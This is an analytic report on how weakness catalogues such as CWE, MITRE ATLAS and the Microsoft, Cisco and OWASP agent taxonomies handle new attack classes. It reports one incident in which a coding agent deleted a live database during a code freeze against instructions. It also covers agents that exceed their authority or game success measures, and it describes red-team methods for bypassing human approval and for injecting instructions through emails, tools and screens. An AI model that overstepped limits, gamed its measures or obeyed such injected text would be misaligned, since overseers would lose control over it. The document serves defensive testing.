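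MITRE added content for mobile applications in 2014 and for hardware in 2020. In September 2026 MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced a *CWE 20th Anniversary Report* on the catalogue's history, growth and use, and a month later it announced version 5.0. The table uses such announcements, including MITRE's *News & Events* (2020), and comparison reports such as MITRE's *Differences between 1.0.1 and 1.1*, *Differences between Version 2.4 and Version 2.5* and *Differences between Version 4.7 and Version 4.8* to trace the growth. "All entries" includes groupings, views and retired entries as well as weaknesses.

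| Version | Date | Weaknesses | All entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLOVER | 2005 | 290 | not stated |
| CWE draft 1 | 2006 | almost 500 | not stated |
| CWE draft 5 | December 2006 | not stated | over 600 |
| 1.1 | November 2008 | not stated | 751 |
| 2.5 | July 2013 | 701 | 940 |
| 3.0 | November 2017 | 714 | 1,023 |
| 3.4 | September 2019 | 808 | 1,189 |
| 4.0 | February 2020 | 839 | 1,251 |
| 4.3 | December 2020 | 916 | 1,335 |
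| 4.8 | June 2022 | 927 | 1,389 |
| 4.20 | April 2026 | 944 | 1,450 |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | 956 | 1,477 |

The catalogue has grown unevenly. Between July 2013 and November 2017 it gained only 13 weaknesses, about three a year. It then gained 202 in just over three years, though the slow growth before that could reasonably have suggested that the list was almost finished. Hardware weaknesses account for at most about half of this increase, because MITRE (2019) had already reached 808 weaknesses before hardware was added. Growth then slowed again, to 28 weaknesses between December 2020 and April 2026. Slow growth may mean that few weaknesses remain or that nobody has yet looked at a new kind of product, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

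The totals also depend on editing. When MITRE splits an unclear entry into several precise ones, the count rises even though nobody has discovered a new weakness. MITRE reported 16 new weaknesses and three deprecated ones in version 5.0, but the totals for 4.20 and 5.0 imply only 15 new ones. The 1,477 entries also include 396 groupings, 58 views and 67 deprecated entries, so more than a third are not active weaknesses.

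### Levels, chains and views

CWE arranges weaknesses at four levels of abstraction. A pillar is at the top of the hierarchy. MITRE's *Deprecated Entries* defines a class as very abstract and usually independent of any language or technology, a base as specific enough to suggest how to detect or prevent the weakness, and a variant as specific to a certain type of product, typically one involving a particular language or technology.

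Reading past the end of a block of memory is a single flaw that falls under five entries at four levels. The pillar is improper control of a resource through its lifetime. Below it are two classes, one for incorrect access to anything that a program reaches by position and a narrower one for memory buffers. Then come the base "out-of-bounds read" and the variant "buffer over-read". Because entries overlap in this way, the 956 weaknesses cover fewer than 956 separate kinds of flaw.

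A chain records that one weakness leads to another. *The Evolution of the CWE Development and Research Views* (Christey, 2008) gives an example. Many programs mark the end of text in memory with a null character. If a program calculates a length incorrectly, it may fail to put the null character in the right place, and another part of the program then reads or writes past the end of the text. Each of these three steps has its own entry. Before the editors learned to recognize chains, they had listed the missing null character twice, once under calculation errors and once under special characters, without noticing the duplication.

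Chains explain some, but not all, of the disagreements that Bishop and Bailey described. In the cases they do explain, two people may be classifying different steps of the same failure. Christey also discusses a Java cleanup routine that omits a required call, which is both a failure to follow a specification and a failure to release a resource. The entry kept both parent categories. Christey concedes that almost any flaw could count as misuse of some programming interface.

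MITRE decided to keep several views of the same list instead of continuing to look for one correct arrangement. The Development view groups weaknesses under headings that programmers recognize, such as error handling or temporary files. The Research view organizes weaknesses mainly by what the software does wrong and to what resource, and leaves out language, technology, frequency and impact. Measuring coverage by familiar headings can be misleading. In one 2008 draft, the category "Web Problems" did not contain cross-site scripting, a very common weakness that lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser, so a team could have tested everything under that heading without testing for it.

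### Looking for gaps from inside the catalogue

The Research view also helped the editors look for missing weaknesses. CWE-118 covers improper access to any indexable resource, meaning anything whose parts a program reaches by position. In 2008 it had only one child in this view, CWE-119, which concerns memory buffers. Christey pointed out that memory is not the only indexable resource. A program also reaches parts of a file by position, so an attacker who controls the position might read a part they should not be able to access. This gap suggests a new entry before anyone has reported such an attack.

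Missing levels can suggest a gap too. CWE-8 is a variant about a particular Java component that a programmer has wrongly opened to remote access. The editors looked for a more general weakness to serve as its parent and found only a very abstract class, about exposing a resource to the wrong parties. There was no base between the two, so Christey inferred that the catalogue was probably missing a weakness at that level.

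The method amounts to making a grid of behaviors and resources and looking for empty cells, and the maintainers of an agent taxonomy could do the same. If their list includes instructions hidden in emails and in calendar invitations, they can ask about every other channel that the agent reads. But the editors derived the rows and columns from weaknesses they already had, through what Christey calls an inductive and informal process. The grid can therefore reveal an untried combination of a known behavior and a known resource, but not a behavior that nobody has thought of, and a full grid would not show that no such behavior exists.

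### Why MITRE retires entries

CWE has grown easily and MITRE has rarely removed weaknesses from it, as Herley's ratchet predicts. In version 5.0, MITRE counts 956 weaknesses in use and only 28 deprecated ones. The full count of 67 deprecated entries also includes 35 categories and four views. MITRE keeps a deprecated entry's number and page, usually with a pointer to a replacement.

Most of the deprecated weaknesses were victims of tidying:

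- Some duplicated others. MITRE moved the content of the entry on miscalculated null termination into the one on improper null termination.
- Some were too narrow. Separate entries for server logs, debug logs and cleanup logs gave way to one about sensitive information in log files.
- Some mixed several problems. "Insecure Temporary File" combined three taxonomies that each meant something slightly different, and it named the affected file without naming the mistake. MITRE retired it in October 2026, twenty years after adding it.
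- Some existed only to make the list look complete. PLOVER sometimes used "other" and "miscellaneous" categories to satisfy the requirement that a taxonomy be exhaustive. CWE's editors prefer to put a flaw that fits no specific entry under a more abstract one.

The last change removes an embarrassing label but works in much the same way, because an abstract parent can hold any flaw its children leave out.

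In 2022, after sixteen years and a public request for comment, MITRE deprecated at least one entry, CWE-365, because nobody had documented a case of the weakness it described. The entry concerned the switch statement, which chooses one of several branches according to a value. The suspected weakness was that a program might evaluate this value twice and that the value might change in between. The entry had probably begun as a misreading of its source, and another entry already covered the problem that the source described.

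MITRE could remove CWE-365 because it depended on a checkable claim about how programming languages behave. Removing a class of attack on agents would usually be harder, because it would require judging that the attack no longer works on any model the taxonomy is meant to cover.

### Complaints from people who use it

CWE users have mostly complained that they can't find the right entry. In 2008, Christey reported that users were frustrated and made mapping errors, and that some chose an entry by its name even when the description plainly did not match. MITRE has been rewriting names and descriptions ever since. In version 5.0 it renamed "categories" as "groupings" because people kept confusing categories with classes. It also added an "Overlaps" relationship for weaknesses that partly coincide, tacitly admitting that nearly a thousand entries cannot all be mutually exclusive.

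The meaning of an entry can broaden with use, as it did for "Insufficient Session Expiration". This entry originally concerned websites that keep a user logged in too long. According to MITRE, people also used it for sites that fail to end a session when the user logs out, and apparently for session fixation, in which an attacker gets a victim to use a session the attacker already knows. In October 2026 MITRE deprecated the entry and split its content. An earlier claim to cover this entry could refer to any of these problems, and a reader would need to see the tests to know which.

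Broad entries cause a similar difficulty. MITRE (2025) found that about 10% of the mappings behind its 2025 ranking of dangerous weaknesses, 2,017 in all, went to entries it discourages using for mapping. This was a slight improvement on earlier years.

Specialists also disagree about individual flaws. NIST's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026) reports 59.5% agreement between NIST's classifications and those of VulnCheck, a security company that issues CVE records. For one flaw, VulnCheck chose cross-site scripting, while NIST chose cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request the visitor did not intend. The comparison covers only a few dozen classifications from one company. NIST explains some of the mismatches by saying that several weaknesses apply and VulnCheck gave only some of them, so the figure partly reflects missing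 labels rather than opposed judgments. It still suggests that a count of classes depends considerably on who classifies the flaws.

### An attempt at a complete scheme without overlaps

NIST's Bugs Framework is meant to fix these problems by starting from operations instead of reported flaws. *Bugs Framework (BF)* (Bojanova, 2024) sorts software operations into classes, such as checking data, moving a pointer to a place in memory, and reading or writing there. Each operation belongs to exactly one class. A weakness consists of a cause, the operation that goes wrong, and the result. The result of one weakness can cause the next, and the chain ends in a failure such as a data leak.

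Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, shows how this works. An attacker sends a server a short message that claims to be much longer, and the server replies with that many bytes, including private data from neighboring memory. In the framework's terms:

1. The program omits a check of the claimed length, so it has a wrong size.
2. It uses the wrong size to move a pointer, which ends up beyond the end of the message.
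3. It reads through that pointer and copies data that it should not disclose.

CWE has one entry for the inconsistent length and another for the over-read, and an analyst who must choose one faces the problem Bishop and Bailey described. An analyst using the framework records both steps and how they connect, so two analysts who understand the flaw should produce much the same description.

It also has a better claim to completeness than a list built from incidents. A programming language defines a limited set of operations on memory, so someone can list them all and ask how each could go wrong. But the result is complete only for the operations in the model, and it depends on knowing what the program should have done. An analyst could describe the cropping flaw in Google's image editor as a missing operation only after deciding that cropping should delete the data. For an agent that reads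 email, an engineer can list the operations of the surrounding software in the same way, but nobody has a comparable list of the operations by which a language model turns a sentence into a decision to act.

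## Attack classes the software catalogues missed and how long recognition took

Testing a product against last year's CWE list misses little if MITRE's new entries only split or rename old ones. A certificate based on that list is less reliable when attackers find a kind of flaw that a careful user of the list would not have looked for. Format string flaws, HTTP request smuggling, speculative execution attacks and prompt injection may all be examples. People demonstrated each of them publicly before CWE had an entry for it, although much of the delay for format strings and request smuggling is because CWE began only in 2006.

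### Format strings

C programs often print text with the function `printf`. Its first argument is a template in which codes beginning with a percent sign mark where other values go. The call `printf("%s", name)` prints a name. A careless programmer may write `printf(name)` instead, which prints the same thing as long as the name contains no percent signs.

An attacker supplies a name that contains format codes. The function has no realistic way to determine how many other values the program passed to it, so for each `%x` in the name it prints whatever comes next in memory. The format code `%n` is more dangerous because it writes to memory. MITRE's *CWE-134* describes an attack that uses four such writes to take complete control of a pointer, after which the attacker may be able to run any code they like.

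MITRE dates the format string flaw to about 1999 and cites a paper on it that Tim Newsham published in September 2000, though C programmers had been using `printf` since the 1970s. The existing classes probably didn't help, because people usually filed format string flaws under buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. *PLOVER* (Christey, 2006) still put both under the heading "Buffer overflows, format strings, etc." But a format string attack can work with a few short codes and need not overflow anything, so a tester who sends very long inputs to find overflows may miss it. Many of the faulty calls are also in error-logging code that rarely runs, so a tester who can't see the source code may never reach them.

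Once people knew the pattern behind format string flaws, source code analysis tools could find them reliably. MITRE now describes these flaws as rare in C and C++ because they are so easy to discover. Listing a class of flaws can therefore do a great deal of good, but in this case someone had to notice the flaw first.

### HTTP request smuggling

Many websites have a proxy that passes visitors' requests to the web server and keeps copies of pages to save time. Requests follow one another down the same connection, so the proxy and the server have to agree on where each one ends. They work this out from a header that gives the length of the request's body. MITRE's *CWE-444* shows what an attacker can do if they disagree:

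1. The attacker sends a request with two length headers, one giving 0 bytes and the other 54. The next 54 bytes look like the start of a request for a malicious page. A request for an ordinary page follows.
2. The proxy uses the length of 54. It treats those bytes as the body of the first request, so the second request it sees is for the ordinary page.
3. The web server uses the length of 0, so the second request it sees is for the malicious page. It reads the request for the ordinary page as the value of a meaningless header.
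4. The server returns the malicious page. The proxy stores it as the ordinary page and gives it to later visitors.

Each machine applies its own rule consistently, so a tester who examined them separately could easily miss the problem. The same mismatch can defeat a filter. In another of MITRE's examples, a firewall scans for "cmd.exe", a string associated with a known worm. The firewall lets the string through because it parses that text as part of a header, while the server behind it parses the same text as part of a request.

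Chaim Linhart, Amit Klein, Ronen Heled and Steve Orrin described HTTP request smuggling in a paper that readers of a technology news site were discussing by 12 June 2005 (Slashdot's *HTTP Request Smuggling* (2005)). The name appeared in the CVE list within weeks, in a record about the Apache web server published on 30 June (GCVE's *CVE-2005-2088* (2005)). The class entered CWE on 19 July 2006.

In 2019, thirteen years after request smuggling got its entry, James Kettle published *HTTP Desync Attacks: Request Smuggling Reborn*. An attacker can also smuggle responses, by getting a browser to read one reply from a server as two. MITRE cites a 2011 page on response smuggling but did not extend the entry to include it until June 2022. Until then, a vendor could have tested everything in the entry's title without testing any responses.

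### Speculative execution

Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results. In January 2018, researchers published two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that recover secrets from the traces this work leaves behind. MITRE's *CWE-1420* reproduces a piece of code that is vulnerable to Spectre:

`if (x < array1_size) y = array2[array1[x] * 4096];`

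The attacker controls `x`. The code checks that `x` is a valid position in `array1` before using it, so a reviewer who looked only for programming mistakes would approve it. But the processor may predict that the check will succeed and continue with an `x` that is too large. It then reads a secret byte from beyond the end of `array1` and uses it to choose a position in `array2`. When the check fails, the processor discards the result `y` but leaves the chosen part of `array2` in its cache, a small and very fast memory. The attacker measures which part of `array2` is quicker to read and works out the secret byte from its position.

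Tools that looked for faults in programs had nothing to find, because the program was correct. Most programmers could not have checked the processor either, because the details of how it guesses are hidden from them. MITRE's *CWE-1037* explains that a tester could in theory check the order in which a processor executes statements, but processors execute so many out of order that finding one that breaks an access rule would be largely a matter of luck.

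Parts of the attack were already known. MITRE's *CWE-1303* cites two 2016 papers, one on attacks against the component that predicts which way a program will branch and one surveying attacks that use processor timing. Speculative execution gave attackers more control over which data leaked.

MITRE published the first CWE entry naming Spectre and Meltdown on 29 March 2018, twelve weeks after the disclosure. The entry came quickly, but it described the problem from a software developer's point of view, as a processor removing or changing a protection the developer had written. CWE did not yet cover hardware, and MITRE was only beginning to explore adding it in October 2019. An entry on sharing hidden processor resources followed in August 2020, and another, *CWE-1342*, in October 2021. A year later, MITRE warned that specialists were still reviewing these entries and might change them significantly.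 An Intel employee proposed a dedicated entry in September 2023, and MITRE published it in February 2024 with three narrower entries beneath it.

Tests for these flaws still depend heavily on the flaws already having been identified. Linux can list the known flaws that affect a machine's processor, and MITRE's example of such a list has twelve, including Meltdown and two versions of Spectre. MITRE rates these checks as highly effective for known weaknesses but warns that they may not help with unknown ones.

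### Prompt injection

Prompt injection was named in 2022. A tool that searches source code for mistakes may miss the vulnerability, since the program may build the prompt exactly as its developer intended. Testing with inputs designed to break other software also does little to reveal it, because the attack can be an ordinary sentence.

The content history of CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection in CWE, shows how it developed:

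- On 27 March 2023 an outside contributor submitted material on prompt injection, and on 22 August another did the same. MITRE later used parts of both.
- On 21 June 2024 Max Rattray of Praetorian, a security company, made the formal submission.
- In July 2024, in version 4.15, MITRE added an example of prompt injection to CWE-77, its existing entry on command injection.
- In November 2024 MITRE released version 4.16, which included the new entry.

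The entry therefore took about twenty months from the first outside submission. Its title is "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", and MITRE still marks its status as incomplete.

A claim to cover CWE-1427 may also mean less than a buyer expects. In its usage guidance, MITRE advises that a different entry may be needed when a product builds prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". Indirect injection is the main danger for an agent that reads email or web pages. A vendor could test only what its own users type and reasonably claim to have tested for CWE-1427.

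Two vulnerabilities from November 2026 show the difference. Users of REMS, a monitoring product, could tell its chat assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its hidden instructions. The CVE record for this flaw has one label, CWE-1427. The other flaw is in how DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source AI tool, finds documents. It has two labels, CWE-1427 and an older entry about accepting untrusted data along with trusted data.

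In April 2026 MITRE collected the 17 weaknesses most relevant to AI, out of the 944 then in its catalogue, in a new view called *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. Only four appear under the heading for weaknesses specific to AI. Three of those, including prompt injection, also appear under the heading for general weaknesses that are common in products without AI, so MITRE has not clearly separated the two groups.

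MITRE acknowledges in a note on the view that, as of version 4.20, it was "still difficult to distinguish common AI/ML related attacks from the underlying weaknesses", and that much recent research had concentrated on the attacks. A developer can find and correct the faulty call behind a format string flaw, but "prompt injection" names an attacker's action, and it is less clear what in the product the developer should correct. The entry lists six stages at which the weakness can arise, including design, training, configuration and integration of the model with other software. An assessor can check that a particular attack failed, but there is no single fault whose absence would show that the weakness is gone.

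### The delays

| Class | First public showing | First CWE entry | Delay | What affects the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format strings | About 1999; Newsham's paper, 9 September 2000 | 19 July 2006 | Almost 6 years from the paper | CWE did not exist until 2006 |
| HTTP request smuggling | By 12 June 2005 | 19 July 2006 | 13 months | CWE did not exist until 2006; response smuggling joined the entry in 2022 |
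| Speculative execution | 3 January 2018 | 29 March 2018 | 12 weeks | The dedicated entry took just over 6 years |
| Prompt injection | Named in 2022 | November 2024 | About 2 years | The entry may not cover indirect injection |

These figures don't establish a typical lag for catalogues, such as two years. Security specialists also share knowledge outside the catalogues, and could evidently know about a class without a CWE entry. Christey posted a checklist of vulnerabilities to security mailing lists between 2002 and 2004, and it later grew into PLOVER. In 2006, jericho wrote on the Open Source Vulnerability Database blog that format strings were among the classes that had traditionally been easy to list.

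For someone relying on a certificate, the time a flaw existed before its first public demonstration may matter more than the delay in the table. Programs had contained calls like `printf(name)` for years before 1999, and processors had used speculative execution for years before 2018. A certificate issued in either period could have used the best list available and still missed the flaw.

Vendors may also discover an attack class privately before it becomes public. The same 2006 post quotes Window Snyder, a former security strategist at Microsoft, as saying the company had found and removed entire classes of vulnerability that Snyder had not seen elsewhere. jericho was still asking what they were. If a vendor keeps such a discovery to itself, other vendors can't test for it and the public catalogue looks more complete than it is.

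These four cases were chosen because they surprised people, so they can show that catalogues miss important classes, but not how often. Estimating that would also require counting the classes that a catalogue listed before anyone exploited them. CWE's editors have tried to find such classes by looking for gaps in their own hierarchy.

### Whether prompt injection was already on the list

A defender of the catalogue could reply that it missed less than the table suggests, because the new classes fit under older, broader ones. The clearest example is prompt injection, which MITRE files under command injection. That class covers products that build a command from outside input without neutralizing "special elements" that could change the command. If a prompt counts as a command, the definition fits quite well. MITRE evidently thought so in July 2024, when it used prompt injection, which did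 not yet have its own entry, as an example of command injection.

However, developers who think of prompt injection as another form of SQL injection, a close relative of command injection, may expect a fix that does not exist. As David C pointed out in a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, language models lack the firm boundary between instructions and data that lets developers prevent SQL injection.

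In its note on the AI view, MITRE suggests that the division between control and data may not be as deep as people in AI think, since CWE mostly describes weaknesses by their insecure behavior, and insecure design, code, configuration or data can all produce that behavior. By that standard, an assistant that forwards private mail on a stranger's instructions has failed in much the same way as a server that runs a stranger's command.

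MITRE's view is reasonable for a catalogue, which has to put related problems where people can find them, but the difference David C describes matters more for certification. An assessor who finds that a database application keeps every query separate from user input can reasonably expect it to withstand untested injections. No comparable check on a prompt gives that assurance. Even if prompt injection belongs to an old class, assessors can't show protection against it with the evidence they use for other attacks in that class.

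### What a tester could have done with the broader classes

A broader class should count as covering an attack if it would have led someone to a useful test or defense beforehand. The four cases differ considerably by this standard.

The parent category of the format string entry is now "Exposure of Resource to Wrong Sphere", which probably would not have led a tester to type percent signs into a name field. An older scheme, the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, puts the flaw under improper input validation. From that, a tester would at least know to try unusual inputs, but not which ones.

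It isn't clear which broader class should be credited with covering Spectre. Three of MITRE's entries use it as an example, and they have four parent classes between them, which concern automated optimizations, observable differences in behavior, resources shared on a chip, and resources passed to the wrong place. The class for observable differences is probably the most helpful, because it would lead a tester to measure whether a secret affects how long an operation takes. Researchers were already making such measurements in 2016, but a tester would still have needed to think of making the processor read a secret during work that it later discarded.

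Request smuggling is the best argument for broad classes. Its parent class, "Interpretation Conflict", suggests finding two components that read the same data and sending them something ambiguous. A tester who applied this method to a proxy and a web server could plausibly have tried two length headers. The method should also be useful for agents. For example, a filter might see only the displayed text of an email while the model also reads text that the sender has hidden.

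Prompt injection falls in between. Suppose that in 2021 a tester had the command injection entry and an early assistant that summarized email. From the entry, the tester would have known to look for places where outside text enters the prompt. With a little imagination, the tester might have written an email telling the assistant to ignore the request for a summary and do something else. But the definition points more directly to tests with quotation marks, semicolons and other characters that have special meanings in commands. An assistant could pass all of those tests and still follow instructions written in plain English in an email.

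The broader class would have been less useful for defense because its remedy is to neutralize special elements, and an ordinary sentence may not contain any. In the newer entry, CWE still recommends keeping model-specific syntax such as markup tags out of the input, although it acknowledges that attackers can use "plain human language". For testing, it recommends adapting known injection techniques to the particular model or system. This is sensible, but two assessors who follow the advice may run very different attacks, so a buyer learns little from a claim to have tested for CWE-1427 unless the assessor also describes the attacks and how they were adapted.

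## How taxonomies of attacks on AI agents changed after a year of use

Taxonomies made specifically for AI agents are much younger than CWE, but several have already been revised. Microsoft's revision is the most informative. The company published its first version in April 2025, spent a year attacking deployed agents, and in June 2026 explained why it was adding seven categories. Other organizations revised their lists over roughly the same period, but they did not all make the same changes.

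### How Microsoft built the first version

*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues) describes how Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their flaws, developed version 1 of the taxonomy. The team interviewed outside developers of agents, then worked through possible failures with groups across Microsoft. It also tested existing systems, reviewed code and threat models, and talked to researchers about designs still in development, so that the taxonomy would cover future agents as well as current ones.

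It is not clear how much of version 1 came from testing. When Microsoft announced it, the company listed failures from its internal tests first among the sources. A year later, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* described version 1 as "largely forward-looking".

Version 1 classifies 27 failure modes as security failures (a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability) or safety failures (harm to users or society). It also labels each one "novel" if it is unique to agents, or "existing" if it already occurs in other AI systems and becomes more serious in agents. Sixteen are security failures. The six novel ones mostly involve systems in which several agents work together, such as an attacker adding a fake agent with the same name as a real one. The ten existing ones include memory poisoning, bypassing human approval, and indirect prompt injection,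 which Microsoft calls cross-domain prompt injection.

Bryan and colleagues wrote that their list "is not exhaustive". They also left out failures that agents inherit from the underlying model, unless working as an agent added something to the failure.

### The seven additions

Microsoft gives four reasons for the revision. Open-source agent software spread quickly, especially OpenClaw, which launched in January 2026. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) became the standard way to connect models to outside tools, and 99 CVEs were published for MCP-related software in 2025. Agents that operate a computer through its screen moved from research into products. The red team also had a year of its own results.

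The table gives the seven new categories, the closest class in version 1, and a judgment about what kind of change each one represents.

| Added category | What the attacker does | Closest class in version 1 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | Publishes a plugin, tool description or prompt template that contains malicious instructions | Tool compromise | New attack surface, at least in scale |
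| Goal hijacking | Redirects the agent's goal with instructions that look like part of the task | Agent compromise | Finer division |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | Has a compromised agent claim a false identity or extra permissions | Agent impersonation | Finer division |
| Visual attack on computer-use agents | Hides instructions in what the agent sees on a screen | Cross-domain prompt injection | Missed in version 1 |
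| Session context contamination | Plants information early in a session that skews later decisions | Memory poisoning | Missed in version 1 |
| MCP and plugin abuse | Exploits the way agents and tools communicate | Tool compromise | Mostly a finer division |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | Gets the agent to reveal its tools, prompt structure or approval rules | None | Known, but underrated in version 1 |

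The attack surface for supply chain compromise appeared only when agents began reading tool definitions from third-party registries, which is why Microsoft calls the category novel. But agents had probably begun doing this before version 1. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) show that ATLAS, MITRE's knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, already had a technique called "LLM Plugin Compromise" before September 2025, and version 1 described a compromised tool that feeds instructions to an agent. The number of hostile components clearly grew afterwards, and included 336 malicious plugins in the marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons. A tester using version 1 would have thought of an attacker taking over a good tool, but perhaps not of a tool that was already malicious when it was installed.

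The supply chain category also overlaps with the MCP abuse category. A poisoned tool description from a public registry fits both, as well as version 1's definition of cross-domain prompt injection. But the MCP category contains at least one attack that had no obvious place before, in which a malicious server overrides the behavior of other servers that the agent trusts.

The two finer divisions are easier to judge. Microsoft concedes that version 1 covered agent compromise but did not sufficiently separate how an agent is compromised from the attacker's aim of changing its goal. Version 1 also covered impersonation by a new agent using a stolen name, whereas trust escalation involves an agent already in the system that lies about its identity or permissions.

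Visual attacks are harder to classify. Microsoft finds "no meaningful precedent" for them in version 1, although the old definition of cross-domain prompt injection covered instructions in any data source, which includes a screen. As with the broad CWE classes, though, the definition would probably not have led a tester to write text too small for a person to read or to place a button outside the visible part of a page. Bryan and colleagues knew that some agents operate user interfaces, because they recommended limiting which parts of an interface an agent can touch. The omission of visual attacks therefore looks more like a gap in the list than a development they could not have foreseen.

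Session context contamination is the clearest omission from version 1 because it was already possible in April 2025, when agents were accumulating context over long sessions. Version 1 defined memory as both short-term and long-term, but its examples of poisoning all used stored memories. MITRE added a very similar technique, "AI Agent Context Poisoning: Thread", in September 2025, nine months before Microsoft's revision.

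Capability disclosure was not new either. OWASP added system prompt leakage to the 2025 edition of its list for language-model applications, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Version 1 left out such problems unless agents made them different, and its compilers evidently thought that agents did not. Microsoft now argues that they do. A chatbot that reveals its instructions mostly embarrasses its owner, but an agent that reveals its tools and when it asks for approval gives an attacker the information needed to plan the next step.

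Someone who treated version 1 as a complete test plan in 2025 would therefore probably have skipped about three kinds of test they could have run, not seven. The number of categories added to a taxonomy is a poor measure of how much the previous version missed.

### What the red team exploited most

The most consistently exploited failure was an old one. Microsoft reports that its testers bypassed human approval "at very high frequency", and it describes three ways of doing so:

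- They sent so many approval requests that the user stopped reading them.
- They exploited systems in which a request for approval is not guaranteed, by influencing whether the agent asks at all.
- They split a harmful action into steps that each seemed too minor to need review.

In several tests, an attack that began with outside content stole data or moved into other systems without the user doing anything except starting the agent. Human approval is often the last defense against injected instructions, so these results matter for any test that assumes a person will catch a bad action.

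Cross-domain prompt injection and memory poisoning were also frequent, and testers often combined them so that a single injection affected later sessions. Injection was the most reliable way to gain access. Testers found session context contamination, one of the new categories, highly effective and hard to detect. Capability disclosure made many of the most damaging attacks possible, and testers could often get an agent to reveal its capabilities just by asking.

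The three most exploited old categories all come from the group that version 1 labeled "existing". None of version 1's six "novel" security categories appears among the patterns that Microsoft reports. But Bryan and colleagues had singled out cross-domain prompt injection as potentially the most significant failure mode. On this evidence, they were better at judging which known attacks would matter than at predicting new ones.

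This evidence is limited because Microsoft's announcement does not give the number of tests or successful attacks, and a red team's findings depend on which attacks it tries and which products it tests. Most of the novel categories require several cooperating agents, and such systems may have been rare among those tested. Microsoft also writes in the announcement that the year's findings "falsified" some of version 1's predictions, but does not identify those predictions or mention removing any category. This fits Herley's ratchet, in which people add entries after successful attacks but seldom remove any when predictions fail.

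Microsoft calls the updated taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". It wants developers to ask of each category whether the failure can occur in their system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it. Yet in the same announcement, Microsoft tells operators to add the seven categories to their "red-team coverage matrix" and testers to treat all seven as mandatory. The two are compatible if the categories are a minimum. Teams need to test them all because these attacks are known to work, but doing so doesn't show that testing is complete. Microsoft expects the list to keep growing as agents gain long-lasting memory on a large scale, create other agents on their own and act in the physical world.

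### Mergers and reused labels

Cisco, the networking company, revised its framework nine months after publishing it, partly in the opposite direction. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains that version 1 had separate top-level categories for goal hijacking, which covered prompt injection, and for jailbreaks, which get a model to break its rules. Researchers disagreed about where the hardest attacks belonged, which made the labels used to build detectors less reliable. Version 2 puts both under goal hijacking and keeps the distinctions at a lower level.

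Cisco also added a category for agents that go wrong without outside instruction. It includes agents exceeding their authority, drifting to a different goal, and gaming the measure of success. If a user, an attacker or a poisoned document introduced the new direction, the failure counts as goal hijacking instead. Cisco separates the two categories because they call for different controls.

These changes make it difficult to compare test results across versions. The code OB-002 meant jailbreaks in version 1 of Cisco's framework but means failures of agent autonomy in version 2. A vendor who reported full coverage of OB-002 under version 1 could repeat that claim today without having run any test for autonomy failures. The number of top-level categories would not reveal the changes either, because the merger and the addition cancel out.

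The same trouble arises when organizations use one name for different attacks. Cisco counts every jailbreak as goal hijacking. Microsoft uses the term more narrowly, for instructions that seem to fit the task and redirect an agent without fully compromising it. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), published in December 2025, lists "Agent Goal Hijack" first and illustrates it with hidden prompts that made an assistant leak data. A claim that a defense was "tested against goal hijacking" could refer to any of these three uses.

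Organizations also classify the same incident differently. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, after being told repeatedly to change nothing. Cisco classifies this as excessive agency because the agent exceeded its authority. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use what appears to be the same incident, at the software company Replit, as their example of a rogue agent, a category they describe as including misalignment and concealment. Cisco has since written a detailed specification for each of its categories, with borderline cases and examples of what does and doesn't belong, and has a language model apply it. This should make its labels more consistent, but it doesn't show that the categories are complete.

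### Growth in MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS lists tactics, which are an attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. At its launch in June 2021, it had 16 tactics and 30 techniques (MITRE, 2021). By September 2025 it had 15 tactics and 66 techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 16 tactics and 84 techniques as of November 2025.

The number of techniques nearly tripled, while the number of tactics ended where it began. Tactics are broad classes, which usually change less than narrow ones such as techniques. Fourteen of the original tactics came from MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, and goals such as stealing data apply to agents too.

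A single popular product can add new techniques to the list within weeks. OpenClaw launched in January 2026, and by 9 February MITRE had analyzed incidents involving it, according to *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026). In May, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reported that the latest phase of work with companies had produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE now releases updates monthly.

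MITRE can also give an entry less weight without deleting it, because each technique now has a maturity level. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used by an attacker in a real incident. A tester with little time can start with the realized techniques. But leaving feasible techniques untested is risky, since most defenders probably considered session context contamination no more than feasible before Microsoft's testers used it to great effect.

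### Gaps in a grid of attacks and defenses

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, looks for gaps more systematically, using a grid of 28 cells. The grid crosses seven layers of an agent system with four time scales. The layers are the model, its planning, its memory, its tools, its communication with other agents, the supply chain for its components, and governance. The first three time scales are for attacks that take effect within a single call to the model, within one session, or across sessions. The fourth covers attacks hidden in the model's training and failures with no distinct moment of attack.

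Chu placed 116 papers from 2021 to April 2026 in the grid, some in more than one cell, for a total of 144 placements. Seven of the 28 cells contain no defenses, and three of those contain documented attacks. The other four contain neither attacks nor defenses, and the grid doesn't establish whether attacks of those kinds are impossible or nobody has tried them.

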